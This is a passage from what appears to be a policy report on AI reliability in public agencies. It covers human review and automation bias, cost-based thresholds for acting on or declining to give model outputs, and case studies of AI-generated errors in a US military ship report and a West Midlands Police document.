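Seeing an AI's answer may also make people less willing to admit doubt. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated participants' willingness to withhold an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy helped, but people with AI advice still withheld judgment much less often than those without it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who said they knew the topic were less accurate when a chatbot was wrong, as were people who trusted chatbots more.

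Finally, reviewers may lose the skill that checking requires. Nicholas Clark, a former intelligence officer with US special operations units, argues in CTC Sentinel (2025) that planners who let a model do their planning lose the practice that makes them good at it. He cites a study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than other writers and increasingly copied and pasted. Writing an essay is very different from checking a benefits decision, so the study is weak evidence about officials. The mechanism is still plausible, because a clerk who no longer works out deadlines will find it harder to spot a wrong one.

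### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many laws nevertheless treat a human reviewer as the main protection against bad algorithms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human review. European data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions, but only with "meaningful human review".

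Green argues that these rules fail because most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking. In his view, the rules also make things worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt tools they would otherwise have to justify or reject. An office could buy a fraud detector that raises many false alarms, state that a caseworker makes the final decision, and comply with the rule. If an honest claimant then loses her benefits, the caseworker is on record as having made the decision, so the agency and the supplier can blame the caseworker for a fault in the tool.

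The newer experiments with wrong advice mostly support Green's view of human checking. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows what an agency would have bought without the rule. American practice offers some support. Brookings found that agencies had stopped flagging some tools because the tools were not the principal basis for a decision. Those tools may work well, but having a human decision-maker helped exempt them from rules that would have required evidence.

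Green proposes that an agency explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would review this explanation, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. Green doesn't want agencies to abandon human oversight or stop using algorithms.

Some systems might pass that test. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which an algorithm helped child protection workers decide which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency's surveillance of Black children also fell. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because it measures what happened to children. The trial shows that workers did better with the tool than without it, but not that they caught its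 errors, so it is better evidence against Green's doubts about algorithms than against his doubts about oversight.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reported a trial with 5,264 observations in which pathologists adopted a wrong AI output and became less accurate in only 12 cases, or 0.2%. This rate of harm is very low, but it reflects the model's accuracy as well as the pathologists' care.

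### Ways to make review work better

Reviewers could form their own judgment before they see the model's. For example, a clerk could work out a deadline from the file and enter it, and software could then compare her date with the model's. If she gets 10% of deadlines wrong, the model gets 5% wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.5% of cases. They will disagree in about 14% of cases, which a second official can examine. People and models probably struggle with some of the same rules, so both will be wrong more often than that. The method also loses most of the time the model would save, so it suits decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

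The evidence for having reviewers answer before they see the AI's advice is mixed. The cadets and the tumour experts both answered first, but while the cadets rarely switched to a wrong answer, the experts abandoned 38 right ones. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which diagnoses improved whether doctors saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. The order may therefore matter less than whether the reviewer can tell good advice from bad.

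Links to sources would let a reviewer check a claim without searching for the rule herself. Gosciak and colleagues recommend word-for-word quotations from policy documents and are now testing whether these make caseworkers more accurate. The idea is reasonable but unproven. The link must also lead to current guidance. If the benefits chatbot retrieved last year's guidance, a reviewer who followed the link would find the old 60-day limit and could think the answer was correct.

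An explanation written by the AI is a poor substitute for a source. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the harm. In another study it cites, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

An agency can also test its reviewers by slipping drafts with known mistakes into their ordinary queue, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing the rest before they reach anyone. The experiments with caseworkers and radiologists used much the same method. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, since people seem to check less when a system is always right, but none of these experiments tested that.

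Planted errors are useful mainly because they measure the share of errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers miss 60 of 100 planted errors, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%. If the model gets 5% of letters wrong, between 2.5% and 3.5% of letters would still go out wrong. The planted errors have to resemble the model's own, including omissions and outdated rules, because reviewers who reliably catch misspelt names may still overlook missing clauses.

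Tests of reviewers should take place during normal work, as a trial in Colorado suggests. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which eight unemployment adjudicators wrote follow-up questions for past claims, with and without an AI tool. All eight found the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per case and did not measurably improve quality. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each set of questions preferred those the adjudicators wrote without the tool to those the department had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or they may have taken more care because they were in a trial. Reviewers who know they are being tested could also take more care than usual, which would make them look better than they are.

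### When review may count towards a requirement

An agency should count human review towards a reliability requirement only if it has measured how many errors its own reviewers miss. Job titles, training certificates and a rule that "a human decides" are not substitutes for that measurement. Without it, the agency should assume that reviewers miss every error, so the model has to meet the requirement alone.

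The measurement has to cover the same task, with the usual workload and the same kinds of error. The agency should use the cautious end of the range, such as 70% in the example above. It should also count the correct outputs that reviewers make wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this by tracking how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is wrong, and how often they fail to switch when it is right. When the agency changes the model, it has to measure again, because the new model may make fewer or different errors.

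Reviewers also need access to the sources, enough time to check them, and the authority to stop an output before it takes effect. They must be free to say they don't know and to pass the case on. A caseworker who has to clear 60 letters an hour, and needs a manager's permission to change one, can't provide much protection, however skilled she is.

Finally, an agency should count human review only towards its limits on errors that the reviewers could have caught. The fraud office can count its caseworkers' checks towards its limit on false alarms, but not towards its limit on missed fraud unless they also examine a random sample of the claims the system didn't flag.

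## How the cost of an error sets the reliability a use needs

Once an agency knows how many errors will get past its reviewers, it has to decide how many it can accept. That depends on how it uses the output. If a fraud detector puts the chance of fraud at 80%, a caseworker has good reason to open the file, but that may not be enough to justify stopping the family's payments. The costs in the examples below are invented for illustration.

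### The threshold for acting

An office can act on an output that is false, for example by stopping payments to an honest claimant. It can also fail to act on an output that is true, for example by continuing to pay a fraudulent claim. Let F be the cost of acting wrongly, M the cost of wrongly not acting, and p the probability that the output is true. Acting then costs (1 − p) × F on average, and not acting costs p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

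p > F ÷ (F + M)

If stopping an honest family's payments does nine times as much harm as paying a fraudulent claim, a benefits office should stop payments only when it is more than 90% certain that the claim is fraudulent. For a tool that looks for faults in a dam, missing a fault might be the more harmful error. If it does nine times as much harm as a needless inspection, engineers should inspect the dam whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%.

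Doctors face the same choice when they aren't sure of a diagnosis. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced the threshold to medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula, with B in place of M and H in place of F. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung.

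A use with a low threshold still needs a good system. The dam's engineers can accept many needless inspections, but not a tool that misses one fault in five. A use needs a strict limit on false alarms when F is high and a strict limit on misses when M is high.

### The threshold for answering

The formula above assumes that nobody can find out more before deciding. A chatbot usually has another option, which is to refer the question to a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can decline to decide. In terms of costs, the system should answer only when

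(1 − p) × cost of a wrong answer < cost of a referral

If a chatbot's wrong answer about a benefit costs £200 on average and a referral costs £8 in staff time, answering costs less than referring only when the chance of error is below 8 ÷ 200, or 4%. The chatbot should therefore answer only when its confidence is above 96%.

The action formula gives the same result. A wrong answer costs £192 more than a referral, and referring a question the chatbot would have answered correctly wastes £8, so the threshold is 192 ÷ (192 + 8). On Kalai and colleagues' scoring scale, this threshold corresponds to a 24-point penalty for a wrong answer.

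The calculation assumes that staff always answer correctly. If they are wrong 2% of the time, each referral costs an average of £12 (£8 plus 2% of £200), and the cut-off falls to 94%.

The 4% limit applies to each answer separately. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses the same ratio, the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error, as the best target for the error rate across all of a system's answers. That target seems too loose, because errors by a chatbot that is wrong 4% of the time cost £8 per answer on average, and the office would do equally well by referring every question. The chatbot is worth having only if its average error rate is below 4%.

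An office may not have enough staff to handle every referral the rule requires. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimises costs while capping the share of referrals. An office that can handle 500 referrals a day could refer the 500 least certain answers. If some of the remaining answers fall below 96%, the office has too few staff for its chatbot.

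### Why the confidence has to be right

Chow's rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated. Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 questions and gives each answer a confidence of 99%, 97% or 80%. If these figures are accurate, the costs are as follows.

| Confidence | Questions | Cost of answering | Cost of referring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7,000 | £14,000 | £56,000 |
| 97% | 2,000 | £12,000 | £16,000 |
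| 80% | 1,000 | £40,000 | £8,000 |

The office should let the chatbot answer the 99% and 97% groups and refer the rest to staff, at a total cost of £34,000. But if the answers marked 97% are right only 90% of the time, answering them costs £40,000. Staff could have handled them for £16,000, so the office would lose £24,000 by following its rule.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the confidence figures need only be accurate enough to place each case on the correct side of the cut-off. The office would make the same decision whether an answer is 97% or 99% likely to be right, so it should concentrate its checks on answers near the 96% cut-off.

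Stating the cost of errors in a chatbot's instructions may not spare an agency this work, because models respond too little to it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure, but the models declined hardly more often than they did at 0.1. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did decline more often as the penalty rose, though not often enough. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a partial response in Google's Gemma 27B, whose decisions depended about two-thirds as much on its own confidence as on the stated threshold.

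Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. An agency therefore can't conclude that a chatbot declines at the right times just because a supplier shows that it often declines.

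Ordinary software can apply the cut-off instead, by referring every answer whose stated confidence is too low. Wang and colleagues tried this on a very hard test with penalties of 10 points or more. All ten models they report scored better, but still below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. Overconfidence probably explains this. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% and differed from its actual success rate by about 50 percentage points.

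Software can also correct overconfidence, using questions whose answers the office has already marked. For one small model and a 75% threshold, Moon found that a correction based on 100 marked questions left the system worse than one that always declines to answer, but a correction based on 200 left it better. At the same threshold, a correction based on one set of factual questions failed on another set. The benefits office should therefore base its correction on its own claimants' questions, not a supplier's.

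Matching reliability to the cost of an error requires a product that provides a usable probability. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked models to choose from a list what a court had decided in an earlier case, and sometimes left the correct option off the list. Most models still chose one of the wrong options. Users of models built to return probabilities could set their own cut-off for accepting an answer, while each ordinary language model offered one fixed balance between wrong answers and needless refusals.

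### When the thing sought is rare

The chance that a flag is correct depends on the base rate as well as the quality of the test. Suppose an agency screens ten million claims, of which 0.5% are fraudulent. Its test correctly classifies 95% of the fraudulent claims and 95% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47,500 | 497,500 | 545,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,500 | 9,452,500 | 9,455,000 |
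| Total | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 9% of the flagged claims are fraudulent. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, about 68% of the same test's flags would be correct. An agency can therefore learn little from a supplier's claim of 95% accuracy until it has estimated its own base rate.

A 9% chance of fraud is far below the 90% threshold for stopping payments, but it might justify having a caseworker read the claim. If reading an honest claim wastes £10 of her time and leaving a fraudulent one unread costs £190, the threshold for reading a claim is 5%.

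Automation bias can change that result. Suppose the caseworker trusts the flags too much and wrongly stops payments on 5% of the honest claims she reads, at a cost of £2,000 each time. The average cost of flagging an honest claimant rises from £10 to £110, and the threshold rises to 37%, so the flags no longer justify even having the caseworker read the flagged claims.

An agency can turn its threshold into a requirement for the test. Acting on the flags is worthwhile only if the share of honest claims that the test flags stays below

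share of frauds caught × (fraudulent claims ÷ honest claims) × (M ÷ F)

Suppose a test catches 95% of frauds. If a flag only leads to someone reading the claim, at a cost of £10, the test can flag up to 9% of honest claims. If a flag stops payments, and a false alarm (F) costs nine times as much as a missed fraud (M), the limit is 0.05%, or about 1 honest claim in 1,900. Stopping payments therefore requires a false alarm rate about 170 times lower, even though the test is looking for the same fraud in the same claims.

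Few tests are likely to be that good on their own, so the agency might add more. A second test with the same accuracy, run only on the flagged claims, would raise the share of correct flags to 64%, and a third would raise it to 97%. The extra tests don't help a claimant if an error in their income record causes all three tests to flag the claim wrongly.

### What makes an error costly

The £200 cost of a wrong answer is an average, and estimating it takes more judgment than applying the formulas. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring risk roughly as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They warn that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

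A small sample of errors can easily miss rare disasters. Suppose that 99 of every 100 wrong answers cost the claimant £20 and the other leads to an eviction that costs £30,000. The average is then about £320, which puts the cut-off for answering at 97.5%. An office that examined 50 errors would have a 60% chance of seeing no evictions. If it saw none, it would estimate the average at £20 and set the cut-off at 60%.

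The direction of a mistake can matter as well as its size. A claimant given a deadline a week too early has to hurry, but one given a deadline a week too late may lose her money. The office could therefore set a higher cut-off for answers that tell people they have more time or don't need to act.

Some errors are easier to reverse than others. An office can repay a benefit that it stopped by mistake, but repayment won't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Errors also do more harm the longer they go unnoticed. An underpayment of £30 a week costs the claimant £60 if someone finds it after two weeks, and £3,120 after two years. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, she may never apply, so the office may never hear of the mistake.

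The number of people an error affects also matters. A clerk who misreads a rule makes mistakes only in her own cases, while a chatbot can repeat the same misreading to everyone who asks. Thousands of people may then need help at once, and the office may not have enough staff to correct the errors quickly.

Finally, a reliability requirement has to state whose losses count, because the person harmed may have had no say in choosing the system. Unlike an official who can stop using a poor translation tool, a claimant can't take her case to another benefits office. The office pays the £8 for a referral, but the claimant bears most of the £200 loss from a wrong answer. If the office counted only its own loss, such as £10 for handling a complaint, then under the formula the chatbot could answer whenever it was more than 20% confident.

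An agency can also reduce the harm from errors instead of improving the model. If giving two weeks' notice before stopping payments cut the harm of a mistaken stop from 9M to 3M, the threshold would fall from 90% to 75%.

### Five uses compared

The ratios in this table are illustrations.

| Use | Acting on a wrong output | Not acting on a right one | Can anyone undo a wrong action? | F : M | Threshold |
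|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation triage: send a foreign document to a linguist | A linguist loses a few minutes | An important document goes unread | The lost time hardly matters | 1 : 49 | 2% |
| Fraud flag: a caseworker reads the claim | Staff lose time, and the claimant faces a small risk of a wrong decision | Fraud continues | Usually | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Fraud flag: the office stops payments | An honest family loses its income | Fraud continues | Partly, by repayment | 9 : 1 | 90% |
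| Benefits chatbot: answer instead of referring | A claimant misses a deadline | Staff handle a question needlessly | Only if she finds out in time | 24 : 1 | 96% |
| Strike decision: attack a target the system identified | Civilians may die | An enemy force can still attack | No | 999 : 1 | 99.9% |

A use that can do less harm may still have a higher threshold. The chatbot's errors are usually milder than a wrong decision to stop payments, but its threshold is higher because referral is a safe and easy alternative to answering. An agency can often justify a high threshold just by making referral easy.

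In military uses, the harm from a miss relative to the harm from a false alarm can change with the situation. *Measuring Reliability*, a training card for British defence project teams, suggests that combat may demand much higher reliability than training. That fits a planned strike, where commanders usually have time to look for more evidence. A ship's crew facing a possible incoming missile could die if they wait, so they may have to fire at a much lower probability that the threat is real. They still need a very reliable system, because both a miss and a false alarm could kill people.

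### Costs that people can't agree on

The formula works only if F and M are on the same scale. There is no agreed scale for comparing a civilian's life with a military advantage, or a week in detention with a missed arrest. The 999 : 1 ratio in the table reflects a judgment that a mistaken strike is far worse than a missed one, but nobody could measure that ratio.

Officials can still use the formula to see what a threshold implies. If they stop payments at 90% certainty, they accept that one honest family may lose its income for every nine frauds they stop. They can debate whether that is acceptable without putting a value on either outcome. Someone who thinks no number of missed crimes could justify detaining an innocent person would need a threshold of 100%. No system can meet that, so that person could never accept a system's output as enough to justify detention.

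People may also agree on the facts but weigh the harms differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues extend the medical formula with a term for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. Similarly, an official who thinks a mistaken stop is three times as bad as a missed fraud would act at a 75% probability of fraud, while a claimant who thinks it is 19 times as bad would want 95%. More accurate data wouldn't settle their disagreement. Djulbegovic and colleagues also report that clinicians haven't widely used the original model, partly because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors use.

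In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues call it impractical to base test penalties on real harms, because these vary with the problem, the application and the users. This is a serious problem for a company that sells a general-purpose model. A benefits office has an easier task because it has only one application and can use appeals and complaints to study how errors harm its claimants, though it will miss people who never complain.

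### The cost of waiting

Deciding not to use an AI system can also harm people. The child protection algorithm that Grimon and Mills studied, for example, reduced hospital admissions for child injuries. Human staff also make mistakes. *Measuring Reliability* requires an AI system to be at least as reliable as the people or methods it replaces, which is a more useful minimum than perfection.

Slow human services can justify a lower cut-off for a chatbot. If one in ten people whom the chatbot refers to a phone line gives up and loses £200, the average cost of a referral rises from £8 to £28, and the cut-off falls from 96% to 86%. Hiring more people to answer the phones would also reduce that loss.

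The decision to launch a system has its own action threshold. Suppose a phone service gives 600 wrong answers a month, each costing £200. A replacement chatbot would give 400 a month if it worked as the supplier claims, or 1,000 if it didn't. Testing it would delay the launch by three months. Without testing, the office would take a month to notice and withdraw a bad chatbot.

Launching a chatbot that doesn't work would cause 400 extra errors, costing £80,000. Delaying one that does work would cause 200 extra errors a month for three months, costing £120,000. The office should therefore launch at once if it is more than 40% sure that the chatbot works. If it would take a year to notice a bad chatbot, launching one would cost £960,000, and the office would need to be more than 89% sure. An agency that wants to launch early needs monitoring that finds problems quickly.

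This argument is much weaker for detention or military strikes, because withdrawing the system doesn't reverse the harm already done. Comparing a chatbot with human staff by error count alone can also mislead, since the chatbot's errors may all fall on one group of claimants.

A pilot can reduce the harm from either deploying a bad chatbot or delaying a good one. If the office gave the chatbot a tenth of the questions during the three months of testing, a bad chatbot that it withdrew after a month would add 40 wrong answers instead of 400. A good one would prevent 60 wrong answers that claimants would receive if the office waited.

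## Errors in intelligence analysis

A benefits office can estimate how often its fraud flags are right by checking a sample of past claims, but a naval commander deciding whether to board a ship has no comparable sample. The commander relies on an intelligence analyst to judge, from incomplete and sometimes deceptive evidence, how likely it is that this particular ship is carrying weapons parts. If the analyst took that judgment from a language model, the commander may be acting on a guess without knowing it.

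### From raw report to decision

Suppose a navy wants to know what a cargo ship is carrying. Collectors supply raw reports, such as an intercepted phone call, a satellite photograph and a copy of the ship's cargo list. Each one records what somebody said or what a sensor picked up, and any of them may be wrong. The analyst works out what they mean together. She considers how each source got its information, whether the high-pressure valves on the cargo list have an ordinary industrial use, and what else she would expect to see if they were for weapons. She then writes an assessment, for example that the ship is probably carrying parts for a chemical plant. Colleagues review the assessment before it goes to the commander, who decides what to do.

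Models can now be used at any of these stages. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, the CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, including some for data processing and translation. It plans to give its analysts AI assistants that help them draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends.

The harm from a model's mistake depends partly on the stage of analysis at which it occurs. If a model mistranslates a phone call, a linguist can listen to the recording again. If it misstates an analyst's judgment in a draft assessment, the analyst can see the error. The risk is greater when the model interprets the evidence, because the analyst may have no judgment of her own to compare with the answer.

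### The Chinese ship report

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

The Indian Express retells the rest of CNN's account. The underlying information came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot public information, secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and details of the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into an intelligence report, which went out through the military. Armed troops were preparing to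 board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

This account rests on four people whom CNN did not name, and the outlets that retold it differ on who said what. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites all four sources for the move to intercept the ship, but only two for the armed troops and the aircraft. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* cites four for everything. One source called the report "entirely false". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the remark that it "almost started a war" to the same person, while The Indian Express attributes it to a second person.

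The outlets also differ on how the secret material reached the chatbot. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot itself combined public information with signals intelligence held by the government. If so, the analyst may never have read the passages behind the answer. The Indian Express reports that the analyst supplied the material, in which case they could at least have checked the answer against it.

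CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond.

Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons want inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to investigate this case and a reported targeting failure. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia cited the near miss when they asked the White House for a briefing by 11 November. The senators' letter relied on press reports and referred to a "potential AI-hallucination", so it doesn't confirm CNN's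 account.

Nobody has published the chatbot's answer, so the type of error is also uncertain. The chatbot may have fabricated an item that wasn't in the manifest, or it may have read a real item correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion, since many industrial parts can also serve a weapons programme. A model that declines to answer more often would reduce fabrication. The analyst would need to consider innocent explanations for the cargo to guard against a wrong conclusion.

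If the account is accurate, human review caught the error, but very late. Officials found the mistake soon after they looked for it, which suggests that a colleague could have found it before the report went out. One source told CNN that similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, though The Indian Express gives no count. Some officials said that rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster, which would leave them less time for such checks.

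### A football match that never took place

A British police case has a much fuller public record. In October 2025, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend its match against the local club Aston Villa three weeks later, on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, largely because of disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played there in November 2024.

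Public criticism followed, and the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing for a review of the decision on 24 October. In a letter to the Home Secretary giving preliminary findings, Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, lists eight inaccuracies in the document the police supplied (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). The best known is a claim that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, a match that never took place. A member of the force told inspectors that the claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI search tool.

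The other errors concerned Amsterdam. The table shows five of them.

| What the police wrote | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200. They had mentioned 5,000 as the figure for an Israeli match in Paris |
| A group of 500–600 Maccabi fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag. Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
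| The fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver. People also damaged other taxis |
| The fans threw members of the public into the river | A pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

*Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the Home Affairs Committee of MPs, found that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also originated in a Copilot query. It does not give the source of each claim, so outsiders can't tell which errors came from the software and which came from the officers. At least one error seems to be human, since the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later admitted that the figure of 5,000 was a "professional assumption".

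The invented match can't have caused the ban, because it first appeared in a document written a week after the decision. Claims from the AI search may have contributed, because the officer in overall command used some of them in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the decision. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but he thought the commanders would have had those inaccuracies in mind. The police also had real evidence of risk, including intelligence that some local people were urging others to "arm themselves" before the match.

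Cooke and the Home Affairs Committee both concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's judgment. Officers had come to see Maccabi's fans as unusually dangerous, and the false claims fitted that view. The force also skipped its own checks. Some of the material bypassed its intelligence unit, and the operation's intelligence lead took no part in preparing the document. The advisory group could have compared the account of Amsterdam with public records, but the committee found that the group did not challenge the police enough.

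The force was slow to establish where the West Ham claim came from. On 1 December Guildford told MPs that it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He wrote to correct this on 12 January, 80 days after the group considered the document. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot, which an officer had used without authorisation. If the force had recorded a source beside each claim, he could have answered correctly when first asked. The case also shows why an agency can't assume that its staff use only approved tools.

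### What the American standards require

According to the government page *IC Analytic Standards*, US intelligence agencies adopted written standards for analysis in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the 2015 version as Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*.

The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft" standards for how analysts reach and present their judgments. These standards apply to every analytic product the agencies issue, so a report written by software must meet them too.

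**Sourcing.** Under the directive, a product should identify the sources and methods behind its judgments and describe what affects their quality, such as the age of the information, the source's access and motives, and possible deception. A model with a search tool can supply a link for each claim, but it usually can't tell whether an informant witnessed an event or had a reason to lie unless one of its documents covers that. Someone also has to open the links, since models sometimes fabricate references. If the West Midlands officers had looked for a match report or a fixture list, they would have found nothing to support the West Ham claim.

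A report on the Chinese ship that met the requirement to describe methods would have disclosed that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Officials would then have had a reason to check the manifest before sending up aircraft.

**Uncertainty.** The directive gives analysts two sets of words for probability and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
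| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

An agency needs to check whether a model uses these words correctly, given the overconfidence that Wang and colleagues found. Of 200 claims that a well-calibrated model calls "very likely", between 160 and 190 should turn out to be true.

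Testing an AI model's reliability is harder in intelligence analysis than in a benefits office because some questions take years to resolve and others never do. An agency can use old questions whose answers it now knows, but those answers may be in the model's training text. To avoid this, the agency would need questions about secret or very recent events.

Even a well-calibrated term such as "very likely" may be too vague for a decision. If a commander should board a ship only when the probability is above 90%, she has to ask for a narrower range, because "very likely" covers both 82%, when she should wait, and 94%, when she should act.

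The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment, and it forbids stating both in the same sentence. An analyst might think it 70% likely that a ship is carrying weapons parts because most of her ten good sources suggest it. She might also say 70% based on one anonymous tip. In the second case a single new document could change her mind, so she has more reason to wait for further evidence. A model that returns only "70%" leaves out this difference.

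Analysts should distinguish what the evidence contains from what they conclude. For example, "the manifest lists 40 high-pressure valves" is information, while "the valves are for a weapons programme" is a judgment. A chatbot can easily combine the two in one smooth sentence. An agency can reduce this problem by having ordinary software copy the relevant line of the manifest, word for word, next to the model's conclusion.

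Analysts should consider other plausible explanations and identify what evidence would favour each. Models may be most useful at this step. A model can list a dozen innocent uses for a high-pressure valve in seconds, including some that the analyst wouldn't have thought of, but she still has to judge how likely each one is. Allen and Peterson found that leading questions can shift a model's estimates, so an analyst who suspects a ship's cargo should also ask the model to argue that the cargo is innocent.

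An intelligence product should explain how its main judgments differ from earlier ones. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, it may rate a cargo as "likely" to contain weapons on Monday and "unlikely" to on Tuesday, given the same documents. The change reflects no new evidence, but the model could easily generate a plausible explanation for it.

Under the directive, analysts should make the most accurate judgments they can, and should not avoid difficult ones "to minimize the risk of being wrong". This limits how far an agency can rely on a model that declines whenever it is unsure. A benefits chatbot can refer a hard question to staff, but many intelligence questions are hard for everyone. In those cases, the directive calls for a judgment with an honest probability, even if that is only "roughly even chance".

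The other three standards require relevance to the reader, clear argument and useful visuals. The agencies must evaluate their products against the directive's standards, but reviewers often can't yet know whether a judgment is true. Models are good at producing clear, well-organised text, so an AI-written report with a clear main message, tidy alternatives and correctly chosen probability words could score well even if it was wrong about the cargo.

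### How a guess becomes a finding

A chatbot's answer can gain authority as people pass it on, even when nobody has added evidence. Suppose a model calculates that a ship's valves are 70% likely to be of a type used in weapons work, and that valves of that type are 70% likely to be for a weapons programme. The chance that both are true is 49%, so the directive's term would be "roughly even chance". An analyst who writes "likely" because each step was likely has overstated the probability. If the next report describes the ship as "assessed to be carrying weapons components", its reader may not realise that there was any doubt.

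The format of a document can have a similar effect. Ynetnews points out that the analyst in the CNN story used AI to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, which military decision-makers are used to trusting. They would probably have questioned a screenshot of a chat. The format normally indicates that a trained analyst has weighed the evidence, but in this case the software may only have copied the layout.

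The West Midlands claims looked better established as more senior people repeated them, although nobody had gone back to the evidence. The officer in overall command put some of the claims in his letter of 10 October. A second commander repeated the letter's inaccurate statements in the document of 24 October, with approval from the most senior level of the force. One officer told inspectors that the force based its main media messages on that document. Senior officers then repeated some of the claims to MPs.

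Repetition is especially misleading when a reader counts repeated reports as separate sources. Suppose 1 in 100 ships of a certain kind carries weapons parts, and a report naming a ship is ten times as likely if the ship is carrying them as if it isn't. One report raises the probability that the ship is carrying parts from 1% to about 9%. Two independent reports raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 91%. But if the second and third reports only repeat the first, the probability is still about 9%. A commander who mistook them for independent evidence could think the evidence met a 90% threshold for boarding the ship.

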